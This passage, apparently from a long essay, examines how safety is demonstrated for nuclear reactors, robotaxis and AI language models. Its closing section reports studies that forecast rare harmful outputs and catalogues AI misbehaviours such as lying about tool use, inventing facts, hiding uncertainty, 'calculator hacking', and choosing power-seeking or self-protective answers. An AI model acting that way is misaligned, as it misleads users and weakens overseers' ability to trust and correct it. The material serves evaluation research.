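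In another respect, the study was too pessimistic. Rasmussen's team expected a melted core to eventually break out of the containment building, usually with little harm to the public. At Three Mile Island, the molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel and the containment held.

### How often cores have melted

By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. Downer cites two estimates of the rate of serious meltdowns up to about that time. The physicist M. V. Ramana put it at about one in 3,000 reactor-years, and Taebi and colleagues put it between one in 1,300 and one in 3,600. The estimate depends on whether analysts count Fukushima as one accident or three melted cores, and on how severe a melt must be to count. At one in 1,300, there would have been about eleven melts by 2011, so that rate presumably includes minor ones.

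Most regulators have endorsed a safety goal of no more than one core damage accident per reactor in 10,000 years, according to *What I Think About When I Think About Fukushima*, an essay by a mathematician who works on risk.

| Estimate or goal | Reactor-years per core melt | Average interval for 400 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Taebi and colleagues | 1,300 to 3,600 | 3 to 9 years |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three cores at Fukushima | 2,900 | 7 years |
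| Ramana | 3,000 | 7.5 years |
| The same three accidents, each counted once | 4,800 | 12 years |
| Usual safety goal | 10,000 | 25 years |
| Reactor Safety Study | 20,000 | 50 years |

Counting each melted core separately makes accidents seem more frequent than they are, because one tsunami caused three of the five melts. Reactors have also run for roughly 6,000 reactor-years since 2011 without another melt. That lowers the rate to about one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, or one every ten years for 400 reactors.

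Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, concluded that the accident record rules out the industry's predictions with very high confidence, even if safety standards varied between regions or improved over time. But the record is stronger evidence against some predictions than others. If the true rate of severe accidents had been one in a million reactor-years, the chance of three or more by 2011 would have been about one in two million. At the Reactor Safety Study's rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, it would have been about one in 27.

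The study also covered only American water-cooled reactors, which have had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 22 percent. So the 1975 figure may have been too optimistic, but the American record is not enough to show that it was. Claims of a million years or more between core melts mostly concern newer designs, which have not run long enough to test those claims.

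### Fukushima: one wrong assumption in both design and assessment

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off the coast of Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. A tsunami about 15 metres high then flooded the site and knocked out the power for cooling (Mecklin 2016), and three cores melted.

The operator, TEPCO, had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres. Downer traces the error to a belief about the largest earthquake that could occur off that coast. Engineers had used this belief to design the flood defences, and regulators assessed the defences with models that used the same belief, so the assessment could not expose the mistake.

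Rasmussen's team had treated the sea similarly, noting that coastal plants had to withstand "the largest waves and water levels that can be expected" and judging the remaining risk negligible. That judgment is reasonable only if those waves and water levels have been estimated correctly. Planners for one reactor on the Mississippi allowed a margin that Fukushima lacked. They combined the heaviest snow in a century, the worst thaw and the largest plausible rainstorm, and arrived at a flood nearly eight times the largest on record.

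The assessment had also assumed that the backup generators would fail independently. The tsunami disabled twelve of the thirteen, most of them in basements. Two generators above ground stayed dry but could not deliver power because water had flooded their switchgear. The remaining generator supplied reactors 5 and 6, whose cores survived.

The invented event tree shows how much such an omission matters. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood cuts off the grid, disables both generators and the steam-driven pump, and prevents repairs. This would add 0.001 to the yearly chance of core damage, about 140 times the total from all the paths in the table. A flood once in 10,000 years would still add 14 times the total. More data on how reliably generators start would not have corrected the error.

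Downer thinks Fukushima was at least partly an epistemic accident, because the original design reflected the best seismology of its time. But he acknowledges in a footnote that the plant may not have reflected the best seismology available by 2011, which weakens the claim. The evidence for that is substantial:

- Geologists had found sand far inland from a tsunami in the year 869.
- In 2002 a Japanese government body warned that a major tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the offshore trench, including near Fukushima.
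- In 2008 TEPCO's own calculations, based on that warning, gave a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. The company asked for further study instead of building new defences, and gave the figure to the regulator four days before the accident.

A parliamentary inquiry called the disaster man-made. Japanese courts later acquitted former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, finding the warning too uncertain to have obliged them to stop the reactors. But TEPCO had cheaper options, such as making the switchgear rooms watertight or moving some of the equipment uphill. The mistaken assumption may have been reasonable when engineers designed the plant, but by 2011 people at TEPCO had good reason to doubt it.

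### Too few reactors, and too many kinds

Downer argues that the nuclear industry cannot learn from experience as aviation does, because its reactors vary so much. Some use pressurized water for cooling, while others use boiling water or gas. Each type has several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local earthquake and flood risks. Engineers have learned broad lessons from accidents, such as not putting every generator underground, but they have far fewer chances to learn the specific details that airliner manufacturers collect.

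After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts often said that the accidents had little relevance to their own countries' plants because the designs were different. Downer replies that if accidents at other reactors are irrelevant, so are those reactors' years without accidents. That seems right, and it means any single design has a very short record.

Downer and Ramana (2020) argue in *Empires built on sand* that reactors are probably less reliable than regulators claim, because engineers need the same knowledge to design a reactor as to predict its failures. A misunderstanding could therefore make both the reactor and the prediction worse. They contrast this with weather forecasting, where a forecaster's ignorance does not make rain more likely.

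The argument is more persuasive about what anyone can prove than about how safe reactors are. Westinghouse estimates that its AP1000 reactor would suffer one core melt in 2.4 million years. By the 3/T rule, supporting that figure would take 7.2 million reactor-years without a melt, or 18,000 years with 400 identical reactors. But a large safety margin can still protect a plant against causes of accidents that its designers never listed. For example, a higher sea wall would have helped at Fukushima whatever caused the wave.

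Downer suggests that regulators should go back to studying the consequences of a severe accident as well as its likelihood. They might then choose different sites, plan for larger evacuations, and avoid placing many reactors together.

### What engineers can check without a meltdown

Engineers can reply that much of the model is testable without core melts, because reactors of different designs use similar valves, pumps and generators. If 400 reactors each tested two generators every month, they would produce 9,600 results a year, enough to check an estimate that one start in 50 fails.

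Engineers can also study precursors, which are events that complete part of the path to an accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes using a risk model to judge how serious a real fault was, such as a broken emergency pump. In the invented event tree, a plant that loses the grid and both generators has about a 7 percent chance of core damage. The model predicts such a blackout once in 10,000 reactor-years, or once every 25 years across 400 reactors. If blackouts happened every two or three years instead, engineers would learn that the model was wrong long before there had been enough meltdowns to show it.

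Davis-Besse shows that a precursor can be very valuable if somebody acts on it. But precursors mainly test the accident sequences that analysts have already modeled. A rare flood can disable every safeguard at once, without years of smaller failures beforehand.

A model can also be useful for ranking weaknesses even if its total is wrong. Rasmussen's team found that a problem with certain check valves, which should let water flow in only one direction, was the largest contributor to core melts in one kind of reactor. The affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. The ranking would stay the same if every estimate were ten times too low, but some estimates are further off than others. The Union of Concerned Scientists complains that risk assessments assume far fewer mistakes by workers than plants actually experience, which could cause human error to be ranked too low. Engineers can correct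 this with better data, but the ranking will still omit any hazard that nobody has thought of.

### Passive cooling and the AP1000

Designers can also remove some of the parts most likely to fail. If the AP1000 loses its normal cooling, valves open and water runs from a roof tank over the steel vessel that encloses the reactor. The water evaporates, and the rising warm air draws cool air in through openings in the surrounding concrete building. The tank holds enough water to cool the vessel for about 72 hours without pumps or outside power.

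This makes a repeat of Fukushima's generator failure much less dangerous, at least for three days. But engineers had decades of experience with pumps and very little with this arrangement. Downer and Ramana describe two disputes that followed.

Arnold Gundersen, a former nuclear industry executive, warned that the openings would let radioactivity escape if the steel vessel leaked, and that the damp air would make corrosion more likely. Westinghouse and the NRC answered that regular inspections would find any corrosion in time. Gundersen pointed to other plants where inspectors had found it dangerously late.

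John Ma, a structural engineer at the NRC, formally objected to the concrete building. About 60 percent of its walls were made of a type of steel-and-concrete module that had proved too brittle in one standard test. Westinghouse lacked the facilities for another test, so it used computer models based on data from similar structures and added a safety margin. Ma thought the software was unsuitable for such an irregular building. He also argued that nobody could choose a safe margin without knowing how the building behaved, which the missing test was supposed to show.

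The NRC replied that the test the module had failed was not meant for this kind of structure, that the code containing both tests was not mandatory, and that the agency could not reject the models without specific evidence that they were inaccurate. It approved the design.

The dispute does not show that the building is weak, and Ma may have been too cautious. But the NRC's last argument is a poor one for a new design, because before a building has been through an earthquake, there will usually be no specific evidence that the model is wrong, even if it is. Six AP1000s now operate, four in China and two in Georgia. Their 40 or so reactor-years without a core melt support an upper limit no lower than about one melt in 13 reactor-years.

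Some critics think regulators pay too little attention to operating experience. Works in Progress' *The bad science behind expensive nuclear* describes how the British regulator spent four and a half years reviewing a design with a flawless safety record and demanded changes to the ventilation, partly to reduce routine radiation exposure by just 0.0001 millisieverts a year. The criticism is strong for routine exposure, which plants can measure every day, but a clean record from a few reactors is much weaker evidence about rare accidents.

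### Licensing designs that have never run

American rules let a company apply to sell a new kind of reactor without first building a prototype. The company can demonstrate each safety feature through analysis, tests, experience or a combination. It must also show that the features work together, and must provide enough data to check its computer models across normal operation and a range of accidents.

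In May 2025, when no NuScale plant had yet operated, the NRC approved a larger version of the company's small reactor, which sits in a pool of water and cools itself without pumps. NuScale had tested the cooling in a scaled-down model at Oregon State University, using electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Engineers can use such a rig to compare their computer predictions with real flows of water and steam, but they still have to assume the results hold at full size.

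TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming uses liquid sodium as its coolant, so records from water-cooled reactors provide little evidence about its core. NRC staff finished their safety review in December 2025 and the commission granted a construction permit in early 2026, but the company still needs an operating licence. It can draw on an unusually realistic test from 1986, when engineers in Idaho stopped the cooling pumps of a small sodium-cooled reactor at full power with its automatic shutdown disabled. The reactor's power fell by itself and the fuel was unharmed. The test is good evidence for the physics behind this response, though TerraPower's reactor is many times larger and has different equipment.

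In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Reviewers will have less time to ask for a missing test or resolve an objection like Ma's. Still, a faster review is not necessarily worse, since a longer one would not produce operating experience.

The rules also let a company test a full prototype instead of relying on analysis and separate tests. The NRC may then require a more remote site, extra safety equipment or limits on operation during the tests. Testing a prototype costs more and takes longer, but it lets engineers find some of their mistakes on one reactor before they build many.

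## Self-driving cars: gathering experience on public roads

A robotaxi company can put thousands of cars on the road, so it gains experience much faster than a company with one prototype reactor, which gains one reactor-year each year. The worst crash it is likely to have will kill a few people rather than contaminate a region. Self-driving cars are also usually compared with human drivers, a less demanding standard than the one for airliners. About one person dies for every 92 million miles that Americans drive, or one per 3.7 million hours at 25 miles per hour. The limit for a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner is about 270 times stricter. Even so, showing that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver takes an enormous amount of driving.

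### How many miles a road test would need

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/T rule, with miles in place of hours, the distance needed is

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

If cars drove that far without a death, their developer could claim with 95 percent confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google had 55 test cars, which had covered about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

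Measuring the death rate or showing an improvement takes far longer. The table gives the distance and the time for the same 100 cars.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

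The last row is for cars that really are 20 percent better, with a four in five chance that testers could show it. A larger improvement is much easier to detect. If the cars prevented 80 percent of deaths, about 580 million miles would be enough, because testers would expect about one death over that distance, compared with six for human drivers.

### What Waymo's record supports

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. The counts below are calculated from the reductions the company publishes.

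| Crashes in which | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone was injured | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Anyone was seriously injured or killed | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to clearly support a claim about injuries. They had three serious crashes, and human drivers would have had 58. The 95 percent range for a count of three runs up to about nine, and nine would still be a reduction of 85 percent. However, Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it can't obtain the police report in time, and a few missing reports would matter when the count is so small.

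The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show how often the Waymo was the vehicle in front.

Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to support a separate claim about deaths, and it doesn't make one. 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 580 million. In August 2026, after the period these data cover, a man died in Dallas when another car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted by CBS News in *Man dies after being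 hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but simulating crashes caused by human drivers can't reveal new kinds of crash that only a robotaxi would cause.

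Waymo did most of this analysis itself, but it has appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can recalculate the results from public crash reports. The insurer Swiss Re led a study of claims over 25 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims. Waymo collaborated on that study, so it is not fully independent. Analysts also caution that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

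### Which human drivers to compare with

Kalra and Paddock used a national average that includes motorcycles, lorries and rural highways. Waymo compares its cars with passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties, and gives more weight to the areas where it drives most. Matching the location matters a great deal because the human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in its San Francisco comparison and 1.95 in Phoenix.

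Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury figures to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82.

The human average, which includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, is the right baseline for estimating what happens if robotaxis replace a typical mix of driving. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver needs a baseline of sober drivers, but there is little public data on how many miles sober people drive. The fact that Waymo's cars are newer than average explains little of the difference in insurance claims. Waymo's reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when its cars were compared only with recent models.

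Waymo also combines crashes from every version of its software. It argues that splitting the record would leave too few miles for each version, and that most of the miles are recent. Combining versions is reasonable for estimating how many injuries the service has prevented so far. But the combined record is weaker evidence about the next version, which may contain a fault that no earlier version had. Waymo relies on a separate safety review before each release to address this risk.

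### What confidence in the design is worth

The 275 million figure does not account for anything known about a car before it drove. Developers usually have such evidence, for example from checks on a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop. Bayesian methods can combine this evidence with road tests, but they normally require a complete probability distribution for the unknown death rate. When there are few or no deaths in the data, arbitrary details of that distribution can determine the result.

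Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer a way around this called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90 percent confident the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The method finds the least favourable distribution that fits this statement. In this example, that distribution puts the remaining 10 percent of the probability just above the human death rate, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one.

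Let θ be the prior confidence, p the human death rate and ε one hundredth of p. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

An initial confidence of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95 percent requires odds of 19 to 1, an increase by a factor of only 2.1. That takes 69 million miles of driving, 206 million fewer than would otherwise be needed.

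| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Death-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 22 years |
| 50% | 273 million | 12.5 years |
| 90% | 69 million | 3 years |
| 95% | None | None |

The result depends heavily on the assessor's prior confidence. As the bottom row shows, an assessor who starts at 95 percent does not need a road test. Suppose an assessor claims 90 percent confidence but the design evidence justifies only 10 percent. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor will report 95 percent confidence, when the evidence supports about 19 percent. The road test is unlikely to expose the mistake. A car twice as deadly as human drivers would have a 22 percent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, but only a 0.25 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without one.

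Under the same assumptions, one death raises the total from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The assessor has allowed that a good car might be almost perfect, so under the least favourable distribution even one death is strong evidence that this car is a bad one.

The detail in the records can matter just as much. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a program that decides whether to override a car's planned move. The program can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger, but some logs record only that it failed. This makes no difference until a failure occurs. After one failure, an assessor who knows its type may need 1,000 times more failure-free decisions to regain confidence than one who doesn't, and in some cases no number is enough. Less detailed logs can therefore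 make a program look safer, even to an assessor who is trying to be cautious.

### Reusing miles after a change

The same method can estimate how much evidence an earlier driving record provides about safety in a new city or with a new software version. Zhao and colleagues start with 69 million miles driven without a death in one city and ask how many more are needed in a second city.

| Confidence that the second city is no more dangerous | Extra death-free miles needed there |
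|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor is 80 percent confident that the two cities are alike, the cars need to drive more miles in the second city than they did in the first. This is because the assessor had strong evidence about the design in the first city, but in the second has replaced it with the weaker belief that the cities are alike.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply the idea to test data that only partly match the new conditions. In their example, a car has driven through winter in one city and will now drive there in summer. The roads and software stay the same, but difficult situations make up 9 percent of driving in summer, compared with 14 percent in winter. The assessors are 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and want to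 show that the car fails in fewer than one traffic situation in 1,000.

In that example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure provide only as much evidence as about 120 in summer. If the car has also handled 200 summer situations, the winter record raises confidence from 84 to 90 percent, and further winter driving adds little. The exact ratio depends on invented inputs, but the approach is better than counting all the old data or none of it.

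Someone must still judge that summer is no worse than winter, by comparing known hazards such as rain and darkness. If summer brings a hazard that nobody listed, the comparison will leave it out, and the winter record will be as little help as the older 737s' record was for the MAX.

### The Cruise crash of 2023

On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

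Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after some collisions, which is often sensible. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact. Engineers Cruise hired to investigate found that a camera had captured the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not keep track of her.

Cruise later estimated that such a crash could happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a human driver, so the chance of seeing one by then was between about 5 and 40 percent. Many more months of ordinary test driving might have revealed nothing. A staged test with a dummy under the car could have exposed the fault in an afternoon, but someone would have had to think of running it. The crash is hard to call an epistemic accident, because people already knew that a car can trap a pedestrian underneath.

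Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to make them stay still after a collision like this one. But its first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Cruise's conduct suggests that the robotaxi industry could not yet rely on the openness that helps air accident investigators.

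### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped bus. Waymo filed a recall that December. Its cars could slow down or stop for a bus and then drive past while the signals were still on, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). To catch this behaviour, testers had to check that a car stayed stopped until the signals went off, not only that it stopped.

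Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. The company said it had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after that date, and it opened a review of whether the update had worked. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The number of incidents alone can't show whether the update worked, because the fleet was growing. If the cars encountered twice as many buses after the update, incidents could double without any change in the rate, although a successful repair should have made them rare.

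This fault persisted while Waymo's crash record remained excellent. It would appear in crash statistics only after a car hit a child. Regulators therefore also need to track dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, much as nuclear engineers study accident precursors.

Another problem emerged when Waymo expanded from surface streets to freeways. In June 2026 the company recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because they might not recognise closed construction zones and ramps on freeways, as ABC13 Houston reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Several had driven into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo's injury comparison covers only surface streets, so it provided no evidence about this fault. The company kept its surface-street service running.

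### Who bears the risk while the cars learn

The men who took TGN1412 volunteered for a drug trial, and robotaxi passengers choose to ride. But other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, such as the woman in San Francisco, have no practical way to opt out of the test.

The main argument for allowing such risks is that people also die while we wait. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and robotaxis may improve faster if they learn on real roads. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents a model for comparing small early risks with larger gains later. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (RAND, 2016) warns that a crash involving immature technology could anger the public enough to stop the industry and delay the benefits.

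The argument is strong if the cars are already safer than the drivers they replace. Waymo reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, so people who never agreed to share the road with its cars seem to be among those who benefit most. The argument is weaker for a new company whose cars have driven few miles, because nobody knows whether they are safer, and the people at risk today may not be the ones who benefit later. It also assumes that companies learn from their failures, and the school-bus incidents show that this can take more than one attempt.

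A safety driver, who sits behind the wheel ready to take over, can prevent some of the harm during early tests. But people find it hard to stay alert while a machine does nearly all the work. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was watching a phone. Safety drivers also complicate the evidence, because when one takes over, engineers have to work out whether the car would otherwise have crashed. Zhao and colleagues warn against basing safety claims on a falling rate of such takeovers.

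Waymo removes safety drivers in stages. In July 2026 it was preparing to run cars without them in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, at first carrying only employees. It was also testing a new Hyundai model with a specialist on board. Carrying employees first protects paying passengers, but people on the street face the same risk whoever is riding.

Gradual expansion limits how many crashes a fault can cause before engineers fix it. Suppose a fault causes one serious crash in every ten million miles and takes four weeks to fix once somebody notices it. A fleet that drives one million miles a week will have its first crash from the fault after about ten weeks on average, and an average of 0.4 more during the repair. A fleet that drives ten million miles a week will have its first after about one week, but an average of four more during the repair. A company can avoid those extra crashes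 by taking its cars off the road while it works on the fault, if it recognises how serious the first crash was.

Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot programmes in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers share liability, and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. Shared liability could help injured people get compensation without first proving which part of the software failed. But if governments and consumers carry too much of the cost, developers will have less reason to hold back a car that isn't ready.

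## AI language models: do tests before release predict behaviour in use?

People send AI language models billions of prompts a day, so experience with them accumulates even faster than with robotaxis. Tests before release use far fewer prompts. A behaviour that occurs once in a million answers has about one chance in a thousand of appearing in 1,000 test prompts, but would appear about 1,000 times in a billion answers. By the 3/T rule, 1,000 answers without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent, which could still mean up to three million failures in a billion answers.

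Developers rely on pre-deployment evaluations, tests run before a model's release, to look for behaviour such as giving instructions for making poisons or lying about finished work. Some researchers are now trying to use these tests to make forecasts that they can check after release.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal one time and harmful instructions the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a prompt produces a particular behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. A tester who collects one answer per prompt learns only whether that answer was bad. The elicitation probability also shows how close the prompt came to producing a bad answer, much as precursor events show how close a reactor came to an accident.

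The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, convert each elicitation probability p into a score that rises with the risk:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that among the riskiest prompts the logarithm of this share falls roughly along a straight line:

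log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to prompts rarer than any they tried. In an invented example, the riskiest 1 percent of prompts each have at least a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 0.1 percent each have at least a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, for prompts ten times rarer. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

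| Share of prompts | Each has at least this chance of producing the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 prompts would probably produce no bad answers, but a million prompts would probably include one that produces a bad answer about once in every 15 tries.

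Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 of them and used the results to forecast how likely the riskiest prompt in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce the instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, the more dangerous kind of error.

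Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one exact harmful sentence, because researchers can calculate that directly from the model's word probabilities. The experiments did not count the same instructions worded differently. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted three quarters of the time whether at least one prompt would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

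They also tested whether different standing instructions, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-protective answers to multiple-choice questions. Where no instruction in the test had raised the probability of such an answer above 50%, the forecasts of its highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points.

In all these experiments, the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts came from the same source, so the results support extending a test to more prompts of the same kind but are weak evidence about prompts of a new kind. Real users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their approach when the first attempt fails. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release. They also never forecast more than about a thousandfold beyond the test, whereas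 going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold extension. Butler and Finelli's reliability growth curves for software had the same weakness.

### Using an unsafe copy to measure rare answers

The forecasts depend on good estimates of elicitation probabilities, and getting these by asking the same question thousands of times takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed why a single answer is not enough. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models that had been trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. More sampling also changed the order of the models. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer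 than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but not after 1,000 answers per request.

To reduce the cost, the researchers alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers much more often. They sample from this unsafe copy and then correct for the alteration. If an answer is 5,000 times more likely from the copy than from the original, it counts as one five-thousandth of an answer. Suppose half of the copy's answers are harmful and all have that ratio. The original's rate is then

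0.5 ÷ 5,000 = 1 in 10,000

In 500 samples, the copy would produce about 250 harmful answers, while the original would probably produce none. The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Aircraft engineers have no equivalent method, because they can't build an airliner that they know will crash exactly 5,000 times more often than the original.

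The method also showed that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers used another AI model to rewrite each request in 25 ways without changing its meaning. One question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, but one rewording had a 19 percent chance. A precise measurement for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how a model responds when users ask the same thing in their own words.

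Estimates for many wordings were more useful. Angell and colleagues could use 30 percent of the rewritten requests to predict the highest risk among the rest fairly well. However, they had split a single collection at random, so the prompts again came from one source. The method also requires access to a model's internal workings and relies on another AI model to recognise harmful answers. They tested it only on single questions to small models that do not reason at length before answering.

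### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a large supply of realistic prompts in its users' past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how its researchers use them to forecast a new model's behaviour:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove information that identifies the users.
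2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next answer.
4. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and an AI grader counts the known kinds.
5. After release, the same grader counts them in real conversations with the new model.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine involved conduct, such as inventing facts or lying about using tools. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

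For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests in advance. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

A forecast is useful only if it beats a simpler guess, for example that each misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation was closer than this guess for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The forecasts made before the release had shown no overall gain over this guess either.

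| Behaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In the first row, lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. It also predicted that invented facts would halve, but they became more common. Frequent behaviours carry the most weight in the score, so this mistake cancelled the benefit of the accurate forecast about tools.

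The simulation did better where behaviour changed most. It was more accurate than the old rate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. This is an advantage for noticing that a model has become worse, but developers don't know beforehand which rates will change.

The simulation also did better than one of OpenAI's usual tests, which uses prompts that previously led models to misbehave. Across three releases, there were 13 large changes in the kinds of harmful content that this test covers. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them, and the usual test seven. Three of the usual test's six misses were ties, because it found no extremist answers from any of the models. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's estimated rates also scored better than the usual test's. After seeing the outcomes,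 the researchers corrected an error that had made the usual test's estimates look worse than they were, which reduced the simulation's advantage. They do not present the corrected comparison as confirmed.

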